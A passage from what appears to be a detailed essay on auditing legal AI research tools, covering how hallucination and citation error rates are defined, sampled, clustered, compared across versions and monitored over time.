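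The exact 95% intervals, 56% to 60% for Westlaw's tool and 62% to 66% for Lexis+ AI, assume that the 1,647 questions were independent, which they were not. A tool that misunderstands one type of rule may repeat the mistake for dozens of states. If results within each of the 40 types had a correlation of just 0.1, the sample would carry as much information as about 330 independent questions, and the Westlaw interval would widen to about 53% to 63%. The 0.1 is hypothetical, but Westlaw's tool did show this pattern on one question, answering "yes" for 49 states when the official list had 38.

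The official list contained many errors. The researchers checked all 181 of STARA's apparent false positives and found that 135 were real rules that the Department's lawyers had missed. Counting these as correct raised STARA's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%. For the commercial tools, the researchers checked only three question types because there were too many apparent false positives to review, including 596 from Westlaw's tool alone. In those three types, 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 were right.

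This unequal checking favours STARA, but it can't explain the whole gap. The 135 missing rules make up about 8% of the questions. If a commercial tool had found all of them, its accuracy would rise by only eight points, to about 66% for Westlaw's tool and 72% for Lexis+ AI. Lexis+ AI might lose points after a full correction, because it answered "no" so often that it probably missed many of the same rules as the Department.

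The tools were not tested under equal conditions either. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to leave out most of the context they gave the other systems. Lexis+ AI accepts 5,000 characters, but its answers depended on how many states a search covered. When the researchers ran 24 questions both as a survey of all states and as searches of three states at a time, 12 answers changed. Accuracy on those questions was 66% in the full survey and 83% in the smaller searches, so an audit that used only one mode could have reported either figure.

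This audit is a stronger validation study than the other two in one respect, because its questions form a defined population. They come from a document that a government agency compiles for real use, and the researchers did not pick individual questions to trip up the tools. But the population is very narrow, with only yes-or-no questions on unemployment insurance, so the results may not hold for contract law or for the general research assistants that the same companies sell. The audit is also not fully independent of the 2024 one, because Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, co-wrote both and helped develop STARA.

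### Newer tests, and tests that stay private

Few of the more recent results concern a product on sale. In October 2026, Vals AI (2026) ran a benchmark that Harvey had released for AI agents, systems that carry out legal work in many steps. Vals used tasks that Harvey had kept out of the public set, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. Performance varied widely, and the models ranked 26th to 33rd completed between 1.7% and 5% of the tasks. The models came from general AI developers, and the benchmark does not measure Harvey's own product.

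A model's score is a poor guide to a product built on it, because the product adds its own retrieval. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) compared eight laboratory systems, built from two retrievers and four language models, on questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. With GPT-5 and a keyword retriever, 20% of answers on data protection contained at least one claim that the reference evidence did not support. With GPT-5 and an embedding retriever, 36% did. Across all eight systems and both bodies of law, the figure ranged from 8% to 48%. A product may therefore need a new audit even if the vendor changes only its retriever.

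*Found a benchmark report on GPT sol, Harvey and Lucio AI*, a post by a user posting as Guest, reports that Harvey scored 7.8% on a Singapore benchmark and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.2%. The Harvey figure is too weak to use because the post does not explain how the questions were chosen or the answers marked.

Vendors and law firms also run their own tests. Thomson Reuters (2026) describes CoCoBench, an internal benchmark for CoCounsel that examines the finished work and checks what the system cited, where each source came from and whether it supports the claim. This is close to the groundedness test in the 2024 study, and it addresses a gap, since an agent can write a coherent memo based on an early mistake. But the company designed the test for a product it sells, much like a party that validates its own document review without showing anyone the sample.

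The Australian law firm Allens (2025) has less reason to overstate the software's performance. It had 23 senior lawyers mark answers from general language models in ten areas of law and published the results. It also benchmarks several specialist products, including Harvey, CoCounsel and Lexis+ AI, but left them out of the public report. Firms that buy these tools may therefore have better evidence about them than anyone has published.

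The public instead sees occasional failures. In April 2026, in *U.S. v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* discusses the case. The lawyer had apparently used the tool after August 2025, so the errors can't be blamed on the 2024 products. But one brief isn't enough to estimate CoCounsel's error rate, and Charlotin's database doesn't provide a rate for AI tools in general.

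## What should count as an error in a generated answer?

An error rate means little until the auditor has said what it counts. A document reviewer makes one decision per document, whether it is responsive, but an answer from a research tool may contain a dozen statements and as many citations, some right and some wrong. The audits so far have handled this in different ways. The 2024 study passed or failed whole answers, Vals AI gave partial marks, and Afane and colleagues asked only yes-or-no questions.

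### Answers, statements and citations

Suppose a tool answers a question about an appeal deadline with ten statements and twelve citations, because two of the statements cite two cases each. One statement gives the wrong number of days, and the only case it cites gives the right number. Another statement is true, but only one of its two cases supports it. An auditor could report three error rates:

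- 100% of answers, since the only answer contains an error;
- 10% of statements, or one in ten;
- 17% of pairs of a statement and a cited source, or two in twelve.

A lawyer who adopts whole answers needs the first figure. The second better reflects the risk for a lawyer who takes a single point from an answer, and the third shows how many bad citations a lawyer should expect when checking them one by one.

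The pair rate misses errors in statements without citations, because those statements form no pair. Magesh and colleagues found many instances in which Westlaw's tool relied on an overruled or reversed case without citing it. They suspect that the tool wrote its text first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. In one answer about when a court may decide several kinds of claim together, the tool added an exception with no citation. The wording matched a Missouri case that the state's Supreme Court had overruled on that issue.

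A pair can also pass when it shouldn't. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. An overruled case can support a statement word for word and still be inadequate for the user's purpose, so a legal audit of pairs has to include all three questions.

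An error rate per statement depends on where one statement ends and the next begins. *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* evaluated a cancer-care tool by splitting its responses wherever a citation appeared or the topic changed. Of the 245 resulting statements, 223 were correct, 16 were incorrect and six were potentially harmful, so 9% were incorrect or potentially harmful. If each correct statement had been cut in two and the rest left whole, the same responses would have had an error rate of under 5%. Auditors therefore have to fix the splitting rule before anyone sees the results. The share of answers with an error doesn't depend on how they are split, which is a good reason to make it the main figure.

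### Longer answers have more chances to fail

If 2% of a tool's statements are wrong and the errors are independent, 18% of ten-statement answers will contain at least one error (1 − 0.98^10). The share is about 10% for five-statement answers and 33% for twenty-statement answers.

The tools in the 2024 study wrote answers of very different lengths. Excluding refusals, answers averaged 350 words for Westlaw's tool, 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues point out that longer answers contain more statements that could be false and take longer to check. If every tool's answers contained one statement per 25 words and 2% of those statements were wrong, about 25% of Westlaw's answers would contain an error, compared with 16% for Lexis+ AI and 13% for Ask Practical Law AI.

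Answer length explains only part of the difference between the tools, though. If Lexis+ AI had kept its error rate per word but written answers as long as Westlaw's, its hallucination rate (excluding incomplete answers) would have risen from 21% to about 31%. That increase is less than half of the gap to Westlaw's 44%. Ask Practical Law AI wrote the shortest answers and did no better than Westlaw's tool.

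The two units can be very far apart in demanding work. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested 28 of them on professional legal tasks in July 2026. Claude Fable 5, the best of them, met 93.6% of the individual criteria but met every criterion on only 14.2% of the tasks, and 13 models did not fully complete any task. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first figure to a customer who cares about the second. (These are not hallucination rates, since a model can also fail a criterion by leaving something out.)

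The unit also affects how large an improvement looks. A chart in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares several older models. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of incorrect claims fell by about two-thirds, from 12.7% to 4.5%, while the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim fell by more than three-quarters, from 22.0% to 4.8%. Part of the gap between these two drops may come from counting only major errors in the second measure. The chart also gives the number of correct claims per response, 7.7 for o3 and 7.2 for gpt-5-thinking, which is a useful check because a model can reduce its errors by saying less.

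### Errors cluster within answers

The figure of 18% assumes independent errors, but a tool that retrieves the wrong statute will probably get several statements wrong in the same answer. Suppose an auditor draws 100 answers with ten statements each and finds that 20 of the 1,000 statements are wrong. The errors could be spread out or bunched together:

| Where the 20 errors are | Statements wrong | Answers with an error | Standard error of the statement rate |
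|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of 20 answers | 2% | 20% | 0.4 points |
| Five in each of four answers | 2% | 4% | 1.0 points |
| Ten in each of two answers | 2% | 2% | 1.4 points |

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true rate, and a 95% margin is about twice as large. The usual formula, which treats the statements as 1,000 separate draws, gives a standard error of 0.44 points in all three cases. In the last case, that is less than a third of the correct value.

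*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains the correction, which social scientists call a clustered standard error. In this example, the auditor subtracts 0.2, the number of wrong statements expected at the average rate, from the number in each answer. The auditor then squares these differences, adds them up, takes the square root of the total and divides by 1,000.

There is also a shortcut for planning a sample. If n is the total number of statements, m the number per answer and r the correlation between statements in the same answer, the sample carries as much information as this many independent statements:

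effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With ten statements per answer and a correlation (r) of 0.2 between statements in the same answer, 1,000 statements give as much information as about 357 independent ones (1,000 ÷ 2.8). If r is zero, they are equivalent to 1,000 independent statements. If r is one, the statements in each answer are either all right or all wrong, so the sample is equivalent to only 100 independent statements, one per answer.

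A correlation of 0.2 is plausible but not established for legal tools. Miller calculated clustered standard errors for Anthropic's models on three existing tests. On a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the usual one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 on a reading test with several questions about each passage, and only 1.10 on another reading test. These results show how much the correction can vary, but because the clusters are groups of related questions, we can't use them to set r for statements in a legal answer.

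Clustering matters most when an audit finds no errors. If all 1,000 statements are correct, the formula for independent draws gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the statement error rate. But the 100 answers containing those statements give an upper bound of about 3% on the share of answers with an error. If errors tend to fill whole answers, as in the last row of the table, the bound on the statement error rate is also about 3%, ten times the bound for independent draws. A sample without errors contains no information about whether errors cluster, so the auditor can't use it to choose between these bounds.

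The safe approach is to draw answers at random, judge everything in each one and calculate the bound from the number of answers with an error. The binomial method used for excluded documents then applies unchanged. An auditor who wants only the error rate among statements could judge one random statement from each of many answers. With a correlation of 0.2 between statements in the same answer, judging 357 statements this way gives as precise an estimate as judging 1,000 statements from 100 answers. Statements from longer answers need more weight because each represents more statements, just as a document from the largest group did in the *Broiler Chicken* sample. Judging one statement per answer saves time, but the assessor has to understand 357 questions instead of 100 and never learns how many answers are entirely right.

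Repeated runs of one question also form a cluster, so Vals AI's 200 questions, each asked at least three times, do not give 600 independent results. Repetition does reduce the effect of randomness in a tool's answers. In Miller's example, where the tool's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, a second run of each question reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Even unlimited runs could reduce it by at most two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

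### Source support in medical answers

Medical researchers have measured statements and whole answers together. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program that tests whether cited sources support what a language model writes about health. An earlier version, described in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, writes questions like those people ask on medical forums and collects each model's response with its sources. It then splits the response into statements and checks each one against those sources.

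The 2025 study covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses contained at least one.

These two figures for GPT-4o are good evidence that unsupported statements cluster in some responses. If unsupported statements occurred independently at a rate of 30%, they would appear in 83% of five-statement responses and 97% of ten-statement ones. Under independence, the observed share of affected responses, below half, would require responses to average fewer than two statements, which is unlikely in a study with roughly ten statement-source pairs per response. If responses with and without unsupported statements were about equally long, more than 60% of the statements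 in the affected responses were unsupported.

A true statement can cite a source that doesn't support it, so the 30% doesn't measure how often the medical advice is false. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

A newer audit, *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, put the same questions to ChatGPT-4o in 2024 and ChatGPT-5.6 Luna in 2026. Its reviewers scored each source's quality separately from its support for the claim. This separation is worth copying because an answer can cite a respected clinical guideline for a claim it doesn't support. But the researchers requested references in a follow-up prompt, so the audit tests whether the model can find support afterwards more than whether it wrote the answer from those sources. The reviewers also knew which version had produced each answer.

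Checking each statement can help developers as well as auditors, because it shows what to repair, which an answer-level failure rate doesn't. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, a 2026 study of medical RAG systems, argues that existing methods don't let anyone verify, trace and correct the individual claims in a long response.

### Refusals and partial answers

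A tool can lower its error rate per question by refusing more often, as Ask Practical Law AI's results showed. A firm can use the rate per question to estimate how many bad answers to expect from a given number of questions. A lawyer who already has an answer needs the error rate per answer given.

The rate per answer is less precise, because refusals shrink the sample. Ask Practical Law AI's results were incomplete for 62% of 202 questions, which left about 77 answers to judge and a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. An auditor who needs a certain number of answers has to start with more questions than that.

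Evaluators must also decide which responses count as answers. Magesh and colleagues classify both refusals and correct but uncited answers as incomplete, but a lawyer who receives an uncited answer has still received an answer. Counting those answers would put Westlaw's error rate per answer between 33% and 44%, depending on how many of its incomplete results were refusals.

It is less clear what to count as an error when a product returns nothing or can't find the right documents. In the October 2025 study by Vals AI, Counsel Stack returned nothing for four questions and Midpage for three because of technical faults. Midpage and ChatGPT each reported that they couldn't find the right documents for another eight questions, but gave some response or explanation. Graders awarded partial points for some of these, especially when ChatGPT then answered from its own knowledge. Including or excluding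 three unanswered questions out of about 200 changes an average near 80% by a little over one percentage point, which is as large as some of the differences between the products.

Sometimes a refusal is the right response. Lexis+ AI should have declined to name any opinions by the fictional Judge Wilgarten. Explaining the user's mistake is even better. When asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate the right to due process, Lexis+ AI replied that only intentional interference can violate it, and cited supporting cases. Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer most questions with a false premise. An audit that counts every refusal as a failure would penalise that tool even where no valid answer existed, so auditors should record separately whether the tool ought to have answered.

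The 2024 criteria also create the opposite incentive. They count a true but partial answer as correct, so a tool could score well by giving one safe sentence and stopping. In *A Dataset of Medical Questions Paired with Automatically Generated Answers*, assessors first judge whether the text as a whole answers the question, then label each assertion as required, unnecessary, borderline or inappropriate (it may harm a patient who follows it). Assessors can then recognize padding by its unnecessary assertions, and a short, safe answer by how few required assertions it contains. Finding required points that no answer mentioned is still a separate task.

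### From a wrong page number to an inverted holding

Lawyers would consider it worse for an answer to state the opposite of a court's holding than to give the wrong page number, but a rule that any inaccuracy makes an answer wrong, read strictly, treats the two errors alike. Westlaw's tool gave the researchers the answer that when a lender receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan, this counts as the return of part of the loan money. It cited *Robers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held the opposite. A lawyer who relied on that answer could give a client the wrong advice, whereas a lawyer given the wrong page of the right case loses only a few minutes finding the passage.

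A simple scale for legal answers could have three grades:

| Grade | Example | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The right case with the wrong page number | The lawyer spends longer finding the passage |
| Moderate | A true statement with an irrelevant citation | The lawyer has to find another source |
| Serious | A holding reversed, or an overruled case presented as current law | The lawyer may give wrong advice |

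An answer with several errors would receive the grade of its most serious error. The boundaries are debatable. Magesh and colleagues counted a citation to an overruled case as misgrounded, but they acknowledge that such a case may still help a lawyer begin research.

How serious an error is differs from how easy it is to notice. In another answer, Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law. That is a serious mistake, but an American lawyer should know immediately that no state court can do this. The error about *Robers* sounds reasonable, and finding it requires reading the case. The tool also reported that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing an announcement by the game's owner. A lawyer who skimmed the decision for the quoted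 words would find them and could miss the error.

Williams argues that lawyers need evidence on how often a tool fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to catch the failure before it does harm. He writes that existing studies of legal AI measure only how often tools fail. He also argues that the acceptable failure rate depends on the task, so a lawyer might tolerate more fabricated citations in an exploratory memo than in a court brief.

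That is a strong reason to publish an error rate for each grade instead of a weighted score. If a serious error counts for ten points and a minor one for one, a tool with ten wrong page numbers gets the same score as a tool with one reversed holding, and a court or client couldn't tell them apart by score.

When serious errors are counted separately, the estimate of their rate is less precise relative to its size, because they are rarer. Suppose assessors judge 300 random answers and find an error of any kind in 45 and a serious one in six. The estimates are 15% and 2%, and the one-sided 95% upper bounds are about 19% and 3.9%. The true rate of serious errors could therefore be nearly double its estimate, while the overall rate is unlikely to be more than about a quarter higher than its estimate. An auditor who cares mainly about serious errors has to base the sample size on their expected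 rate.

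## Which questions should be sampled, and how long does the result stay valid?

After deciding what counts as an error, an auditor has to choose which questions to test. This is barely a problem in document review, because every document exists before the audit begins and the auditor can sample from a complete list. There is no such list of the questions lawyers will ask a research tool next year. The tool may also change before then, and even an unchanged tool can give different answers to the same question.

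### Can anyone sample something unique?

Williams's earlier objection that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents rests on these differences. Document review is measurable, he argues, because software sorts a fixed set of documents, people can establish the right label for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate. He thinks generated text lacks all three advantages. Checking some outputs takes as much work as producing them. Estimates that depend on "repeated trials with stable ground truth" are not possible for a unique document. A single fabricated citation in a court filing is a different kind of failure from missing 5% of the responsive documents.

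The uniqueness argument leaves out the process that produces the documents. A fixed tool's answers to a defined stream of questions, such as those that one firm's employment lawyers ask in March, can be sampled just as an excluded pool can, even though no two answers are alike. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari model both situations. In their fixed-corpus model, the items and their correct labels are fixed and only the choice of sample is random. In their population model, items arrive from an underlying distribution, and the guarantee applies to that distribution. They treat each query-passage pair as an item when they discuss retrieval, and an auditor can treat each question and its answer the same way.

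Even a single question can be tested repeatedly. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the answers to one prompt as independent random draws, each of which either contains a hallucination or does not, so each prompt has its own hallucination rate. The right answer to a legal question can change, but it rarely does during the few weeks of an audit, so a dated answer key is stable enough.

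Williams asks for measured failure rates for each legal task. Such a rate is useful only if results for some outputs help predict results for others, so his proposal depends on the generalisation that his objection rules out.

He is right that the rate does not establish whether a particular answer is correct. He does not mention that it also describes only the period sampled. A random sample of March's answers supports a claim about March. Applying the result to April assumes that lawyers will ask similar questions and that the tool will work as before, and a larger sample does not justify those assumptions.

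### Where the questions come from

| Source | What the error rate describes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of logged questions | The tool as those users actually use it | Outsiders can rarely see the logs |
| Questions written by experts | The tool on what the experts consider typical or important | The experts may misjudge what users ask |
| Bar exam questions | The tool on tidy questions with agreed answers | Someone has already picked out the relevant facts |
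| Questions designed to provoke errors | The tool at its weak points | The rate depends on how hard the author tried |

The source of the questions can matter more than the choice of model. Das and colleagues tested their laboratory systems on two sets of questions, one from an existing benchmark and one handwritten by an outside legal expert. On the civil code, the system with GPT-5 and a keyword retriever made unsupported claims in 8.3% of its answers to the 168 benchmark questions and 33.8% of its answers to the expert's 71. The exact 95% intervals, 5% to 14% and 23% to 46%, do not overlap. On data protection law, however, GPT-4 with an embedding retriever made unsupported claims less often on the expert's questions (4.2%) than on the benchmark questions (20.1%).

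The GPT-5 system with the keyword retriever had the best result of eight on the benchmark's civil-law questions but tied for second-worst of the six tested on the expert's questions. A buyer could therefore have chosen a different system depending on which set they relied on. The researchers conclude that the systems ranked consistently on both sets, which is roughly true of the weakest model but not of the GPT-5 system.

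Bar exam questions are easy to grade, but they leave out part of a lawyer's work. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that legal benchmarks present the facts in a sensible order, with irrelevant details removed. They regard the scores as an upper bound on how well a model would perform for people who represent themselves in court, who may bury or omit the facts that matter. When they added typing errors or sentences about beautiful scenery to 100 multiple-choice law exam questions, the accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell. The experiment is too small and the models too old to show how much real questions would lower a current product's score. Lou and Shin accept that these benchmarks may be a reasonable guide when a lawyer writes the prompt.

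Questions designed to provoke errors are an efficient way to find weaknesses. One used by Das and colleagues asked how European data protection law requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, although the law has no such requirement. On 26 false-premise questions about that law from the expert's set, the GPT-5 system with the keyword retriever failed 31% of the time, about twice its rate on general research questions. Converting the 31% into an overall error rate would require knowing how often real users start from a false premise.

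Logs of real use would show this, but they contain clients' facts and lawyers' strategies. Williams notes that a New York court held in June 2026 that a litigant's prompts have conditional protection as trial preparation material. A firm can keep its logs private by having its own lawyers judge the sample and publishing only the counts. Outsiders then have to trust the firm's judgments, just as litigants have to trust an opponent that validates its own document review. Williams proposes test software that organisations can run on their own data, which would at least standardise the method.

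Vendors control their logs and access to their products. In the October 2025 study, Vals AI discovered late in the grading that one question named the wrong jurisdiction. The vendors had already revoked access, so Vals could not ask a corrected version and had to drop the question.

Even in a complete log, the measured error rate will fall without any improvement in the tool if lawyers learn that it is bad at tax questions and stop asking them. Many logged questions are also follow-ups, so an auditor who draws "What about Ohio?" has to judge the answer in light of the earlier conversation. Vals sent each question on its own and acknowledges that lawyers do not work this way.

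### Combining different types of question

An auditor can measure the error rate for each type of question separately, then weight the rates by how often users ask each type. Statisticians call this stratified estimation. The *Broiler Chicken* protocol used the same arithmetic to combine results from its three groups of documents. The figures below are invented.

| Type of question | Error rate | Share at Firm A | Adds to A's rate | Share at Firm B | Adds to B's rate |
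|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 4% | 70% | 2.80 points | 40% | 1.60 points |
| Multi-jurisdiction | 15% | 25% | 3.75 points | 50% | 7.50 points |
| False-premise | 30% | 5% | 1.50 points | 10% | 3.00 points |
| All questions | | 100% | **8.05%** | 100% | **12.10%** |

The same tool's error rate is 50% higher at Firm B, only because its lawyers ask more difficult questions. A test with equal numbers of each question type would give 16.3%, the plain average of the three rates, if nobody applied the weights. That is not the error rate at either firm.

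Drawing equal numbers of each question type can still be a good way to sample. Suppose the auditor can test 600 questions. Drawing them in Firm A's proportions gives 420 routine, 150 multi-jurisdiction and 30 false-premise questions, with a margin of error of about 2.1 points on Firm A's overall rate. Drawing 200 of each type widens that margin slightly, to 2.3 points, but narrows Firm B's from 3.4 points to 2.8 and the margin on the false-premise rate from 16 points to about 6. A test that several firms will use should therefore include many questions of the rare types.

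Reweighting assumes that each type of question has the same error rate at both firms, which can be badly wrong. In the civil-law tests by Das and colleagues, the GPT-5 system with the keyword retriever failed on 10.2% of the benchmark's general research questions and 30.8% of the expert's. The second figure is rough because the expert's set had few questions of this type, but the difference suggests that questions of the same type can be harder in one set than in another. A firm that uses someone else's error rates should check them against a small random sample of its own questions.

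The shares can be wrong too. Users do not label their false premises, so somebody with legal knowledge has to read a sample of the log and count them. If questions with false premises actually made up 10% of Firm A's log, with correspondingly fewer routine questions, the overall rate would be 9.35%.

Grouping questions by type is worthwhile only if scores differ between types. Vals found that scores averaged 14 points lower on its 14 multi-jurisdiction questions than on the others, although ChatGPT's score did not drop. A firm with mostly multistate work would therefore have reason to reweight the published averages for the legal products, but 14 questions are too few to do this precisely.

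### Asking the same question again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but even at zero a commercial model is not fully predictable. In *Matter of Weber*, an October 2024 New York court decision, a judge tried to reproduce a calculation that an expert witness had made with Microsoft Copilot. One court computer returned $948,209.63 and another slightly more than $951,000. The judge wrote that the differences were not large, but that their existence called into question Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence.

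Differences can be larger on contested points of law. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote short questions about which side should win in 500 federal appeals that had split the judges two to one. They asked three models from 2024 each question 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis, because the model had weighed the arguments differently. Inconsistent answers are therefore not necessarily wrong, but a lawyer who asks only once will not learn that the tool could have given the opposite answer.

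Running each question once gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. If a tool answers a question correctly 70% of the time, a single run has a 30% chance of counting as an error, which is also a user's chance of receiving a wrong answer. Averaging several runs avoids bias too. But an auditor who scores only the best of three answers, or the majority answer, is not measuring the error rate that a lawyer who asks once would face.

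As Miller's example showed, repetition makes the estimate more precise, but only up to a point:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between runs ÷ number of runs) ÷ number of questions

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both kinds of variance by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. For the typical model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%, as much as adding about a third more problems would. Treating every run as a separate problem made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for predicting results on new problems.

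Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs to learn how much the answers vary, then using the rest of the budget for more questions. Their figures come from programming tasks with the model set to a low temperature. Repeated runs could matter more for legal questions as finely balanced as the split appeals.

### When a rate expires

An error rate applies to the version of the tool that was tested, and a newer version is not necessarily better. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the default ChatGPT model and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference.

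| Model | Fabricated citations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 25% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% |

The increase from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is too large to be due to chance. A firm that had measured the 2024 model and kept using that figure would have underestimated the rate more than fivefold. The newer models also put more citations in each document, so each has more chances to contain a false one. The table is evidence of how much rates can change, but not of how today's tools perform, because it covers general models rather than legal RAG products and GPT-5.1 is no longer current.

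A change of version may affect some users more than others. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 experiment in which prompts that left out necessary information were twice as likely to get worse results after a change of model or prompt. An audit that uses only complete, careful questions could miss that decline.

Even if the model stays the same, the vendor may replace the retriever, add documents to the index or rewrite the hidden instructions that accompany each question. Williams adds that performance is often unstable even within one named version. The law also changes. A tool or answer key that correctly described the constitutional right to abortion in May 2022 was wrong by July unless someone had updated it.

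Williams would repeat the evaluation whenever the tool, the law or the test data changes. He also cites a proposal by Jonathan Franklin and colleagues for a "living benchmark" that is rerun every quarter. A firm needs both rules, because testing after each change depends on the vendor announcing the change, and a quarterly test can come almost three months after it.

To find out whether an update made a tool worse, the auditor should put the same questions to both versions. Suppose the old version got 24 of 300 questions wrong and the new one got 36 wrong. If each version had answered a different set of 300 questions, two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large about 10% of the time. But if both answered the same questions, and 18 were wrong only in the new version and six only in the old one, equally good versions would show a split at least this uneven only about 2% of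 the time.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reports the smallest difference that researchers could reliably detect on 164 programming questions. It was 11 percentage points when they ignored the pairing, 8 points when they compared results question by question, and 2 to 4 points when they also averaged repeated runs. Repetition helps more here than it did for Zhou and colleagues because hard questions are hard for both versions, so their difficulty largely cancels out of the comparison. Much of what remains is randomness in the answers, which averaging reduces.

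The paired test detects a change, but it does not show that the old error rate still holds, because the vendor may have tuned the new version on the test questions or lawyers may have started asking different ones. Estimating the current rate requires a new random sample.

### Sampling live use without fooling oneself

A firm can have assessors judge a few random answers every week instead of waiting for the next scheduled test. But if it looks at the results repeatedly, it has the same problem as an auditor who keeps extending a sample.

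Suppose a tool's true error rate is 8%. Assessors judge 100 answers a month, and the firm suspends the tool if they find 15 or more errors. The chance of a false alarm is about 1.3% in any one month but about 15% over a year. If the error rate doubled to 16%, the firm would fail to suspend the tool in roughly one month out of three.

Statisticians solve the problem of repeated looks with a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after every observation. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines a 95% sequence as one with at least a 95% chance that every interval in it contains the true value. The auditor may therefore stop at any time and for any reason, including a disappointing result.

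One construction works like a series of bets. For each possible error rate, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against that rate, at odds that would be fair if it were the true one. If it is true, the gambler has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching $20. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which discusses these methods as a foundation for continuous monitoring but uses simpler thresholds in its own evaluation, identifies this result as Ville's inequality. The auditor rules out every rate against which the gambler has reached $20. If the gambler spreads the stake evenly over all the alternative rates and the first n answers contain no errors, the result is:

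upper bound = 1 − (0.05 ÷ (n + 1))^(1/n)

This is the earlier formula for a clean sample, with 0.05 replaced by 0.05/(n + 1). After 299 clean answers the bound is 2.9%, whereas a sample size fixed in advance would give 1%. Getting below 1% takes 984 clean answers, or about 470 if the auditor tunes the bets beforehand for a tool that rarely errs. Howard and colleagues find that their intervals can stay less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over a very large range of sample sizes. The extra width is reasonable for a firm that intends to keep checking the results, but wasteful for one that needs a single certificate.

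Two newer methods are meant to reduce the human work. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) combines automated scores with human checks of selected items. If an automated grader marks 6% of all answers as wrong, and human checks show that it understates the error rate by two percentage points, the corrected rate is 8%. The interval has to allow for uncertainty in both the grader's rate and the correction. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses predictions based on earlier models' results to choose which questions to ask a new model, and its interval remains valid even if those predictions are poor. This method suits a test with a fixed list of questions better than live use, where users decide what to ask.

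A sequence can still be valid when the tool's accuracy has recently declined. The betting formula assumes that the error rate stays constant. Howard and colleagues also provide intervals for a rate that changes, but these cover its average since monitoring began. If a tool is wrong on 2% of its first 900 answers and 20% of the next 100, the average is only 3.8%. The firm therefore has to start a new sequence after every known update and report recent results separately in case of an unannounced update.

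## How can an auditor find the sources that an answer left out?

Suppose a research tool explains a rule of New York law and cites three trial court decisions. All three exist, remain good law and support the explanation. But the answer omits a decision from last year in which a higher court narrowed the rule. An assessor can check every citation without finding this error.

A missing source, unlike an invented case, is an error of omission, which Williams argues a review of the text cannot catch "even in principle". His example is a New York judge's complaint about AI-generated filings that ignore controlling decisions of the Appellate Division, which hears appeals from the state's trial courts. Williams reports this as a major problem, but the judge's own article, *AI and the Courts* (Lebovits, 2026), lists "jurisdictional slippage" only as one of several weaknesses to look for, along with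 invented authorities and inconsistent dates. It also advises lawyers to ask, "Are seminal cases cited?" That is the right question, but a reader who doesn't already know the seminal cases can't answer it from the text alone.

A specialist often does know them, so Williams slightly overstates the point. He may also be too optimistic about his remedy, which is to redo the research. Like the searchers in the 1985 study, a second researcher can miss a case without knowing it. An auditor can redo the research for a random sample of questions, but still needs a way to check whether the new research is complete.

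### The elusion test applied to retrieval

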